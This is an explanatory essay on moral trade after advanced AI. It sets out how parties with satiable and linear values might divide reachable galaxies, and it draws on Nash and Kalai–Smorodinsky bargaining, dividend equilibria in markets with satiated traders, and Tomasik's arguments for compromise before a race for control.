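# Moral trade between satiable and resource-hungry values after advanced AI

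## Values that can be satisfied and values that always want more

Moral trade is trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. Suppose one neighbour cares a great deal about farm animals and another about the state of the river. The second eats less meat, the first gives up Saturdays to clear rubbish from the banks, and both think the world has improved. Over the past decade or so, researchers have asked in a small literature what such trades could achieve if advanced AI lets people settle space and they have to decide who gets what.

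Some people want a free, happy and prosperous society, and one planetary system is enough room for it. Total utilitarians judge a population by the sum of its wellbeing, so for them twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. Suppose the two groups agree that the first keeps the Milky Way and the total utilitarians take every other galaxy that a civilisation from Earth could reach, about 20 billion of them. The first group then has all it wants, with hundreds of billions of stars to spare, and the total utilitarians give up roughly one part in 20 billion of the reachable galaxies. This example comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They conclude that each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

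The first group's ideal is called common-sense utopia. MacAskill (2025), writing with Moorhouse in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay, describes it as a society of a hundred billion people at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. People settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals suffer very little. People can live beyond Earth, but in the argument the whole society fits inside our solar system.

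### How much there is to divide

The figure of 20 billion galaxies comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Space is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, so nothing that leaves Earth today, not even light, will ever reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything inside that limit the affectable universe. Ord calculates from an estimate of the density of galaxies that it contains about 17.5 billion of them, and rounds up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. These galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 10²². An earlier count by Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe*, came to about 2 × 10²¹.

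The bargain would still work if these numbers were far off. Galaxies vary enormously in size, so the Milky Way need not hold exactly one 20-billionth of the stars. If it has 200 billion stars, its share is between one part in five billion and one part in 500 billion. Ships travelling at only a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth as much matter, perhaps 20 million galaxies. The total utilitarians would then give up one part in 20 million, which is still very little. Ord also calculates that every year of delay in setting out puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, so by ceding the Milky Way the total utilitarians would lose about as much as by leaving four months late.

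Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, most of them dwarfs. If settlers could reach only the Local Group, the Milky Way would hold a large share of the resources available to them. Giving the first group the whole Milky Way would then require others to give up a lot, although a single planetary system would still be a negligible share.

Ord's limits also depend on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Data from DESI, a survey that maps galaxies to trace that expansion, contain hints that the density varies over time. The evidence is 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other measurements researchers combine with the survey (UC Santa Cruz, 2025), and physicists require 5 sigma to claim a discovery. If the acceleration turned out to be temporary, more of the universe would probably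 be reachable, and one galaxy would be an even smaller concession.

### Three shapes of value function

Divisions can be compared using a value function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a party prefers. When the result is uncertain, the party prefers the gamble with the higher expected number, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse set human extinction with no worthwhile successor at 0 and the best feasible future, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at 1. Futures in between are valued by comparing them with gambles. If someone considers a guaranteed future exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best one and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, that future has a value of 0.3 for that person. A mostly-great future is one with a value above 0.5. MacAskill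 and Moorhouse leave aside moral views that don't fit this scheme, such as those on which some outcomes can't be compared.

What matters for the bargain is how the number climbs as a party gets more resources to use in the way it thinks best.

For a total utilitarian, twice as many galaxies, used well, are about twice as good. This is a linear, or resource-hungry, view. A person with linear values must rank a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above the certainty of a common-sense utopia around one star. If a near-best future has a value of 1, the gamble has a value of about 0.00001 and the sure thing something like 10⁻²². MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a person might still think it wrong to take the gamble, since a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle which acts are permissible. Linear values needn't be altruistic, since someone who wants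 as many copies of himself as possible also has them.

A second kind of person always values having more resources, but values each addition less than the last. The usual model is a logarithmic function, on which every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, so going from one star to ten is as good as going from a billion to ten billion. Dividing the logarithm of one plus the number of stars held by the same expression for all 10²² stars puts this function on the 0-to-1 scale. The Milky Way, counted as an average galaxy of 500 billion stars, then gives a little over half of the maximum, and a tenth of the affectable universe gives 95 per cent.

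These percentages depend on the unit used to measure resources. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. If resources are measured in multiples of that instead of in stars, the Sun alone provides 38 per cent of the maximum and the Milky Way about 71 per cent.

The third shape rises quickly and then goes flat. Its typical holder wants a good life for a family or a people, and once they have it, more resources add nothing. The function is bounded, so no amount of resources can push it above a fixed ceiling, and it reaches that ceiling early. The satiation point is the amount of resources beyond which the holder gains nothing, or almost nothing, and a view with a low satiation point is satiable. Philosophers dispute whether any defensible moral theory has this shape, but it seems a natural enough description of what a person might want for those close to them.

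| Resources held | Linear | Logarithmic (counted in stars) | Bounded, satiation point at one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10⁻²² | 0.01 | 1 |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.53 | 1 |
| A tenth of the affectable universe | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Half of it | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| All of it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each number is a fraction of that party's own best outcome, so it does not show who is better off. A total utilitarian with half the galaxies scores 0.5, even if it has filled them with an enormous number of happy lives, while a contented family in one house may score 1. The two scores cannot be meaningfully compared or added, because 0 and 1 are set separately for each view. When both parties in the Milky Way example score close to 1, this means only that neither could do much better by its own standards.

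### What a good agreement would change

Whether a deal is worth making depends on the status quo, meaning what each party gets without an agreement. Suppose that without one the two groups would race for control of everything, each with an even chance of winning, and the loser would get nothing. Before the race, each group's expected value is 0.5. Under the Milky Way division, the first group gets 1 and the second gets 1 minus one 20-billionth, so the deal roughly doubles each group's expected value. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off by its own values and none worse off.

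The first group needs one star and holds a galaxy, so it could still give the second group a little more value by handing over the rest, without losing any itself. When no such change remains, the parties have reached the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. On a graph with the first group's value on the horizontal axis and the second group's on the vertical axis, this pair's frontier runs almost level along the top to the corner where both have nearly 1. For two linear groups with incompatible aims, the frontier is a straight diagonal, since every galaxy that one gains the other loses. An even chance of winning everything already lies on that diagonal, so dividing the galaxies can't make both groups better off.

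Who gains from the trade depends on the status quo. If existing law had already given each group half of the galaxies, the first group would start at 1 and the utilitarians at 0.5. Handing over the first group's surplus would still be a Pareto improvement, but the utilitarians would get all of the gain, and the first group would have no reason of its own to agree. Forethought notes more generally that the outcome of any bargaining depends heavily on how power is distributed among the parties and on what happens if they fail to agree, and that this can change over time.

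Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China both value resources logarithmically. Each controls 10 units and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give it 10,000 units and leave the other with 1. Each government would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is midway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. A promise to share would give each side 5,000 units. If both governments had linear values, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, so sharing would be very slightly worse than racing.

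Whether both sides would accept an even split also depends on their chances of winning. A government that put its chance at 95 per cent would value the race at about 6,300 units, so it would reject an even split but still accept a larger share. By the paper's estimate, an even split suits both sides only if each side's chance is between roughly 8 and 92 per cent. As one side pulls ahead, the gain from sharing shrinks towards zero.

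### Why advanced AI raises the question

Very capable AI brings the wealth, reach and means of enforcement that such a bargain needs, possibly all within a short period. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so there is vast room for growth even close to home. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers widespread settlement of space fairly likely within our lifetimes, and the first wave of settlers may end up holding essentially everything that anyone will ever use, so the division of resources may happen only once. Forethought expects that superintelligent systems could make contracts practically unbreakable and find mutually acceptable deals with very little effort. Forethought's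 *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence could pursue a stated set of goals for millions of years or longer.

Trades across such distances are hard to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a case in which Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible, while Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl in return. From afar, computers that run copies of Earl probably look like computers that run hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl may not find out for two million years and will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. The proposed remedy is to put an AI enforcer aboard every probe, strong enough to check and compel compliance on the spot. Its proponents say they would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the enforcers would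 stick to a narrow code. An enforcer has less to do under the Milky Way division than under Earl's deal. Each group uses its own territory as it likes, and neither has to inspect what the other produces there, so the enforcer mainly has to guard the border.

People have begun to argue about the starting shares, too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation for governments, comes with a supplement on the governance of space. A reply on LessWrong, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, objects that under this plan the distribution of wealth before advanced AI would become permanent ownership of galaxies. For the total utilitarians of the first example, how well they do could depend almost entirely on their starting share. The people who want one good society need only enough to secure a single star, and they may be able to trade the rest for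 other things they care about. Other people fall between these two cases because their wants level off slowly, late, or only in some respects. For any such mixture of values, how close can every party come to its own maximum?

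## Bargaining and exchange theory, 1950 to the 1990s

Economists had studied versions of that question for decades before anyone applied it to dividing galaxies. Bargaining theory deals with two parties who could both gain by cooperating and must choose among many possible agreements. Exchange theory deals with people who trade what they own at market prices. If nobody owns anything yet and one party needs very little, bargaining theory supports the hopeful answer that both can come close to their maximum. If the party that needs little already owns most of the resources, both theories make such an outcome hard to reach, because the others have nothing to offer that party in return.

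### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's tastes and bargain equally well. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's wellbeing without the other's consent, which rules out theft and threats.

Nash sets each person's value function to zero at the outcome without an agreement, so each number measures a gain over that outcome. The unit is arbitrary, so multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten must not change the solution. The two people can also choose between agreements by lot, so a fair bargain may be a coin toss over who gets a prize.

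Nash then laid down three conditions. First, the two people never settle on an agreement if another would make both better off. Second, if their possible gains are symmetrical, they gain equally, since neither is better at bargaining. Third, if they would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that contains it, because they had already passed over the missing options. Economists call this third condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

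The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two people's gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution. To prove it, Nash picks units so that this agreement gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No possible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and otherwise the 1-and-1 agreement, would have a product above 1, the maximum. So all possible agreements fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were possible, symmetry and the refusal to waste mutual gains would lead to gains of 1 and 1. By the condition about shorter lists, removing the points that are not really possible does not change that choice.

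In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each rates every item on his own scale. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60.

Equivalently, under the rule, resources should move from one party to the other as long as this raises the receiver's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the giver's. A party with small needs therefore does well, because the first few galaxies multiply its gain many times over and reduce a resource-hungry party's gain by only a small percentage.

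### A satiable and a linear party divide the universe

Suppose a satiable party S and a linear party L divide all reachable resources, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Call the total 1 and S's share x, so that L's value is 1 − x. The Nash solution is the x that maximizes S's value times (1 − x). This share depends on how S's value levels off as x grows.

In the simplest case, S's value rises linearly with its share x up to a satiation point t, which is less than half of everything, and then stays constant. S's value is min(x/t, 1), and L's is 1 − x. Below t, the product of the two values is x(1 − x)/t, which rises with x because x is less than one half. Above t, the product is 1 − x, which falls. S therefore gets exactly t, which fully satisfies it, and L gets 1 − t. If one star satisfies S, S gets one star and L gets the rest of the Milky Way. If S's satiation point were above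 one half, S would get only half, because beyond that L's percentage losses would outweigh S's percentage gains.

A sharp cut-off is unrealistic, so suppose S's utility is x/(x + k), which always rises with its share x but never passes a ceiling. S is halfway to the ceiling when its share is k. Let k be 10⁻¹⁰, or two galaxies out of 20 billion. The product of the two parties' utilities, x(1 − x)/(x + k), is largest where x² + 2kx − k = 0, so x is very nearly the square root of k, or 10⁻⁵. S then gets about 200,000 galaxies, 100,000 times what it needs to get halfway, and both parties reach about 99.999 per cent of their maximum.

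S falls short of its ceiling by about k/x and L falls short of its own by x. The product is largest when these shortfalls are equal, so x is about the square root of k. If a single star were enough to bring S halfway to its ceiling, k would be 10⁻²² and each party would fall short by only one part in a hundred billion.

With logarithmic wants, S's value has no ceiling and keeps rising as S gets more resources. If that value is ln(1 + x/k), with the same k, the product is largest where (1 − x)/(x + k) = ln(1 + x/k), which gives x ≈ 0.048 when solved numerically. S gets 4.8 per cent of the resources, around 950 million galaxies, and 87 per cent of the value it would get from owning everything. L gets about 95 per cent of its maximum, and would have to give up everything to provide S with the remaining 13 per cent. The result again depends on the unit: counting in stars, with k = 10⁻²², S gets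 2.1 per cent of the resources and 92 per cent of its maximum, and L gets 98 per cent.

The faster S's utility levels off as it gains resources, the fewer resources it gets and the less it minds. This is a general property of the Nash solution. When the agreement involves no chance, the more risk-averse bargainer gets the worse deal. If L instead bargained with a second linear party whose aims were incompatible with its own, each would get half the resources and reach only half of its maximum.

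These divisions depend little on the assumption that both parties end up with nothing if talks fail. If failure instead leads to an even race for everything, so that each party's status quo is half of its maximum, the S with a sharp cut-off still gets exactly t, provided t is below one third, and the S with a ceiling still gets about 10⁻⁵. The logarithmic S gets 5.2 per cent instead of 4.8.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

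L might complain about the sharp cut-off. If S is satiated at 49 per cent of all resources, Nash's rule gives S all it wants and leaves L with 51 per cent.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution. They replaced the condition about shorter lists with a monotonicity condition, under which L should not come out worse if the possible agreements change so that L could have more than before at every level of value S might insist on. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

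Nash's rule can violate that condition when a party becomes easier to satisfy. Suppose S gets 75 per cent of its possible value from the first quarter of the resources and the remaining 25 per cent evenly from the rest. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both give S a quarter of the resources, and both parties reach 75 per cent of their possible value. Now suppose S's wants change so that 30 per cent of the resources satisfy it completely. Whatever share of its possible value S insists on, L could now have more than before. Yet Nash's rule gives S the full 30 per cent, and L drops from 75 to 70 per cent. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, both parties rise to about 77 per cent.

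For the S with a sharp satiation point, equal fractions mean that x/t = 1 − x, so S's share is t/(1 + t) and both parties reach 1/(1 + t), which is 67 per cent when t is 49 per cent. For the S with a ceiling, the condition gives the same equation as Nash's, so the division does not change. The logarithmic S would get a tenth of the resources, and both parties would reach 90 per cent.

| S's value function (k = 10⁻¹⁰) | S's share, Nash | Value to S and to L, Nash | S's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Value to each, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
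|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| ln(1 + x/k) | 4.8% | 0.87 and 0.95 | 10% | 0.90 |
| x/(x + k) | 0.001% | 0.99999 and 0.99999 | 0.001% | 0.99999 |
| Satiation point at 10% | 10% | 1 and 0.90 | 9.1% | 0.91 |

Values are fractions of each party's own maximum. Which of the two rules is fairer is disputed, but the choice matters little for a common-sense utopia. With a satiation point of one planetary system, the two divisions differ by less than that system. Neither rule reliably predicts what people do, since laboratory experiments have not consistently supported any of the standard bargaining solutions.

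### An owner who wants nothing more

So far neither party has owned anything at the start. Now suppose that S already owns 90 per cent of the resources, its ownership is completely secure, and L owns the other 10 per cent. One planetary system is enough to satisfy S. If S handed over everything else, L's value would rise from 0.1 to almost 1. But S has nothing to gain, because L can offer it only more resources. The first group was in the same position when the law had already given it half of the galaxies.

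The Nash product can't be used to choose between agreements here. S gains nothing from any of them, so the product is zero whether S hands over everything it doesn't need or nothing. Nash considered only cases in which both people could gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs the same assumption.

S, the satiable party, wouldn't lose by giving its surplus to L, the resource-hungry one, so it might do so. It might equally refuse because negotiating would take a little time, or because it feels vaguely uneasy about what L would build. Slight goodwill toward L would lead it to give the surplus away. The model leaves out these small costs and preferences, which would decide the outcome.

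Trade is no easier if S has no sharp satiation point. If the S with value x/(x + k) again owns 90 per cent, giving up all but 200,000 galaxies would lower its value by only about 0.001 per cent of its maximum, and L would reach 99.999 per cent of its own maximum. S would still lose, so L would have to compensate it. But L has only galaxies to offer, and giving those back would undo the deal. The first two parties could agree because neither owned anything yet. A later trade requires L to have something besides galaxies that S wants.

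### Why markets leave a surplus idle

Economists usually expect markets to prevent this kind of waste. The formal basis is the first welfare theorem. Under this theorem, when everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and prices balance supply with demand, the result is Pareto efficient, meaning it lies on the Pareto frontier. The theorem assumes that no trader is ever satiated.

A short proof in Border (2019), *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy*, shows where the assumption that traders are never satiated comes in. Suppose some other way of dividing the goods were better for one trader and worse for nobody. The trader who prefers it must be unable to afford her new bundle, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it were cheaper and just as good, they could have bought it and spent the change on a little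 more of something they wanted. The new division would therefore cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because it consists of the same goods at the same prices.

The step about spending the change fails for a satiated trader. She may be exactly as happy with a bundle that costs a billionth as much, because there is nothing more she wants to buy.

In *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, Hammond (1997) states that market outcomes are always weakly efficient, meaning that no other possible division makes everybody better off at once. To guarantee full efficiency, Hammond adds a mild condition, local non-satiation, which means that some arbitrarily small change would always make the consumer better off. Weak efficiency holds trivially when the market includes a satiated S. Since S can't be made better off, no other division can make everybody better off, even if S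 leaves nine tenths of the universe unused.

No price for galaxies would move S's surplus to L, which could use it. At any positive price, L can afford only what it already owns. S can do no better than keep all it has, and if it does, supply matches demand and the surplus sits idle. Selling would be just as good for S, so it might instead offer everything except one planetary system, but L could not afford any of it. At a price of zero, L would want more galaxies than exist.

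Economists dispute whether anyone is truly satiated. Hammond finds non-satiation plausible for private goods because consumers always desire some luxury, however rich they are. Allouch and Le Van (2008), in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, answer that any moderately greedy person is sometimes satiated, and that people have limited time in which to consume. Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, gives two cases in which the situation itself causes satiation. One is markets with fixed prices, where ration coupons balance supply and demand, and the other is lotteries over a fixed number of indivisible objects.

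### Dividends from unspent budgets

In *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices*, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026) work through Hylland and Zeckhauser's standard example of the lottery case in numbers. The goods can be pictured as three houses, one of type A and two of type B, for three people who each need one. Each person starts with a one-third chance of the A house and a two-thirds chance of a B house. The first two people value A at 2 and B at 1. The third values A at 0 and B at 1.

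The sensible outcome is that the third person gets a B house for certain and the other two toss a coin for the A house. All three gain, the third from 2/3 to 1 and the others from 4/3 to 3/2. But no prices produce this outcome. If A costs more than B, the first two can't afford an even chance of A. If B costs more, the third can't afford a B house for certain. At equal prices, the first two would both buy the A house outright, but there is only one.

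The right prices are 2 for A and 0 for B, which makes each person's starting chances worth 2/3. The third person takes a B house for free and leaves 2/3 unspent. An even chance of A costs 1, so the other two are each short by 1/3. If the third person's unspent budget is split equally between them, they can buy exactly what they should get.

*Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* (Drèze and Aumann, 1986) made this a general definition. A trader's budget is the market value of what she owns plus a dividend, and the dividends share out what satiated traders leave unspent. A dividend equilibrium is a set of prices and dividends at which supply equals demand. In *On the equivalence between the rejective core and the dividend equilibrium* (2010), Miyazaki and Takekuma trace the idea to the coupons that Drèze and Müller used in 1980 for markets with fixed prices. Mas-Colell's version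 is the "Walrasian equilibrium with slack", in which traders may spend somewhat more than their holdings are worth.

Dividends also put the idle galaxies to use. With the price of the whole universe set at 1, S has a budget of 0.9 and needs to spend only t, the price of one planetary system. L receives the unspent 0.9 − t as a dividend. Together with its own 0.1, this gives L a budget of 1 − t, enough to buy everything S does not need.

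This doesn't settle who should get the surplus when several parties want it. Dreze and Aumann note that their definition is too broad, because every Pareto-optimal division can be supported by some system of dividends and prices. They narrow it down with the Shapley value, a rule that credits each participant with the average of what they add when participants join in random order. When there are very many small traders, this rule gives dividends that are never negative and depend only on which trades are open to a trader, not on her preferences. A trader with a wider range of possible trades gets a larger dividend, but she would get nothing extra for wanting galaxies more than her neighbour does.

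Without some such rule, a satiated owner also makes agreements unstable. Suppose S owns 90 per cent, and L and another linear party, M, own 5 per cent each. If S gives its surplus to L, then S and M could leave together and use their joint 95 per cent for themselves. S would be no worse off and M would be far richer, but L could then make S the same offer. If a group can leave whenever some members gain and none lose, no division is stable. If every member has to gain, S never leaves, and even a division in which S leaves its surplus idle counts as stable. Miyazaki and Takekuma report that Aumann and Drèze had already found the first definition of stability too strict for markets with satiation and the second too loose. Konovalov's "rejective core" lies between the two. It lets some members of a breakaway group bring what they owned at the start and others bring what the agreement gave them.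 In large markets, it consists of exactly the dividend equilibria.

Dividend equilibria do not always exist. Braverman and colleagues describe three traders and three goods, A, B and C. The first two traders each own half a unit of A and half a unit of B, and they value A most. The third owns only C and wants B. The second likes C slightly better than B, so she and the third would both gain by swapping. To keep the others from buying up A and B, A has to cost more than B, and B more than C. But then the swap leaves the second trader with extra money, which she tries to spend on more A than is available. Nobody in this market is satiated, so there is no unspent budget to share. The proposed remedy is a second currency that prices the swap of B for C but cannot buy A.

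Allouch and Le Van raise a more basic objection: someone has to collect the unspent budgets and hand them out, which is costly and fits badly with the idea of a decentralised market. They prove that a market can reach an equilibrium without dividends if every satiated consumer would be just as content with more than trade could ever bring them. The S with the planetary system meets this condition, since it would not mind owning ten universes. But in the resulting equilibrium, as already described, S keeps its 90 per cent and L stays at 10, so resources can still go unused.

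With dividends, L gains because a planner passes on S's spare purchasing power, but S still has no reason of its own to want the arrangement. S gains only if L can supply something else it wants, such as security. Suppose S runs a 1 per cent risk of losing everything, so that its status quo is worth 0.99, and L can remove the risk by guaranteeing S's borders. Both can now gain, and the Nash product works again. S gains 0.01 as long as it keeps one planetary system, so the product is largest when S hands over everything else, which it had no use for. L's value then rises almost tenfold, to nearly 1.

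## Arguments of 2013 and 2014 for dividing the future

Before anyone owns the galaxies, no party has the security that L could sell to S, because whoever loses the contest for control may end up with nothing. In 2013 the essayist Brian Tomasik argued that people with rival values should therefore strike a deal before anyone wins. In 2014 Nick Bostrom and Wei Dai each asked how a utilitarian and a more self-interested person, or those two sides of one person, should divide the whole reachable universe. The linear view's large claim on that universe goes back to a 2003 paper.

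### What a total utilitarian stands to lose

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by leaving the stars unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. The energy of each could run computers at 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Humanity therefore loses roughly 10³⁸ potential lives for every century of delay. If only biological humans count, and ten billion could live around an average star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

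Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of decades wastes very little of that time. Lowering existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a later Forethought paper, describes this as an argument addressed to risk-neutral total utilitarians, who value a 50% chance of something at exactly half the value of having it for certain. Bostrom thought the argument also applied to many other views, provided that some significant part of what they value keeps adding up as the population grows.

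The same arithmetic should make a total utilitarian willing to bargain. Giving up one galaxy in 20 billion is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the others by even one in 20 billion.

### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two ideologies racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. The winner will be able to impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so its expected value is 50.

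The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species, and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as victory. Both sides would get 60 per cent of the value of victory for certain, instead of an expected 50 per cent.

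This works because neither side cares equally about everything it is fighting over. The ecologists may care more about the diversity of species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. On a graph of the two sides' values, the Pareto frontier then curves above the straight line of expected values from a fight at different odds. On one curve that Tomasik uses, the ecologists' value is 100 minus a hundredth of the square of the welfarists' value. Raising the welfarists' value from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' value by 1, but raising it from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' value by 19. Both sides can have about 62 at once.

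The numbers are invented, and some ecologists would value the offer less. Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to know that predators live in his woods, even if he doesn't see them, and would be less satisfied with robot ones.

The terms depend on what each side could expect from fighting on. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they will refuse anything below 80, and the welfarists will refuse anything below 20. Tomasik applies the Nash solution to the same curve and gets about 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. A side's chances depend roughly on its money, its political and cultural influence, its technology and its room to grow. Tomasik expects the small movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, so he thinks it shouldn't settle early for little. Start-up founders face a similar choice when a buyer makes an early offer, and holding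 out can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Tomasik concedes that a bargain of this kind weights people by their power ("might makes right") and sees no way around it, though many people think everyone deserves an equal say. The wild animals in the example have no power, and the agreement protects them only because the welfarists care about them.

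The division can depend on more than power, however. Suppose one party wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and the first is twice as likely to win. Dividing by power gives two thirds of the resources to paperclips. But if the staple-makers can fit paperclips inside their staples without using extra resources, they can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources, and both sides do better.

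Fights are common even when both sides would gain from compromise. Two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury. Tomasik suggests, among other explanations, that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Even moderate overconfidence would prevent a deal between the ecologists and the welfarists. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 65 per cent, no point on Tomasik's curve satisfies both, because they can't both get more than 62 per cent.

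### Compromise as insurance

The case for a deal is stronger when one party wants little. Tomasik writes that many egoists may want just one immortal copy of themselves, or five or ten for backup. People who care about the survival of the human race could also get what they want using very few resources by cosmic standards.

If the version of S with a sharp satiation point t fights L for everything, S wins with probability q. Without a deal, S's expected payoff is therefore q and L's is 1 − q. In the race between the Milky Way group and the total utilitarians, q was one half.

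If they instead agree that S gets t for certain and L gets the rest, S's value rises from q to 1, and L's rises from 1 − q to 1 − t. If t is a single star, both end up with practically all they could want, whatever the odds were.

| Chance that S wins everything | S's value without and with the deal | L's value without and with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 and 1 | 0.1 and nearly 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and nearly 1 |
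| 1% | 0.01 and 1 | 0.99 and nearly 1 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 and 1 | 0.999999 and nearly 1 |

Tomasik compares this to insurance. A large insurer is indifferent to risks of a few million dollars and a householder isn't, so the householder pays more than the expected loss and both benefit. Only one of the two needs to dislike risk. If S has an even chance of winning, it gives up ten billion galaxies in expectation and receives one planetary system. That is an enormous loss by L's standards, but S is still much better off.

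A wide range of splits would benefit both sides. With even odds and a satiation point of one star, S gains from any share above half a star, and L gains as long as S's share is below half the universe. Bargaining rules such as Nash's give a specific split within that range.

L is buying out S's chance of winning, so L gains only if that chance, q, is larger than the share S receives, t. This condition is easy to meet when t is one star out of 10²². Buying out a person with a one-in-a-trillion chance would bring L the equivalent of ten billion stars in exchange for one. The difficulty of negotiating with billions of people separately might be a bigger obstacle, and Tomasik suggests that egoists could band together, as employees do in a group insurance plan. Those with more power could get better cover. Someone with no chance of winning would have nothing to trade and would have to rely on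 other people's goodwill.

Overconfidence is much less of a problem here than it was between the ecologists and the welfarists. Even if S and L each put their own chance of winning at 99 per cent, S still prefers a guaranteed star and L prefers a guarantee of everything else.

Insurance doesn't benefit two parties with incompatible aims if both value resources linearly, because their Pareto frontier is a straight line. An agreement could save only what fighting would destroy.

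### Different materials, and parties that prefer the gamble

Linear parties can still gain from trade if they need different things. Tomasik gives the example of paperclip makers and people who want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. The paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon for steel, while the other group needs stars to power simulations. For a linear party, a chance p of winning everything is as good as owning a fraction p of everything, so the two can bargain as if each already owned that fraction, and swap planets for stars.

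Suppose stars provide 90 per cent of the possible value for one side and planets the other 10 per cent, with the figures reversed for the other side. An even fight is worth 50 per cent of the maximum to each. If the first side takes all the stars and the second takes all the planets, each gets 90 per cent. The gain would shrink if advanced technology made it easy to turn one into the other.

Parties can also trade over how they produce what they want. Some may run computations that involve suffering because those computations are efficient, and negative utilitarians, whose first concern is to reduce suffering, may object. Tomasik treats this suffering like pollution. The negative utilitarians could give up their chance of controlling some stars if the other parties used slightly less efficient methods that cause no suffering. Later authors listed more things that parties with different values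 can exchange.

Tomasik also describes a party that would refuse an even split. It believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so with all the matter M in the reachable universe it could build a brain worth M². A 50 per cent chance of getting all the matter is therefore worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half yields a brain worth only (M/2)², or M²/4, so the party prefers the gamble. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare.

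Parties with increasing returns can still make deals. The party with the giant brain would want at least 71 per cent of the matter in exchange for an even chance of everything, because it values matter by the square of its share, and the square of 0.71 is about one half. A linear rival with the same odds would never concede that much, but S would, because it wants only one star. The party with the giant brain would lose almost nothing by letting S have it. Two parties with increasing returns could agree to toss a coin for everything, which would at least spare them the losses of a war.

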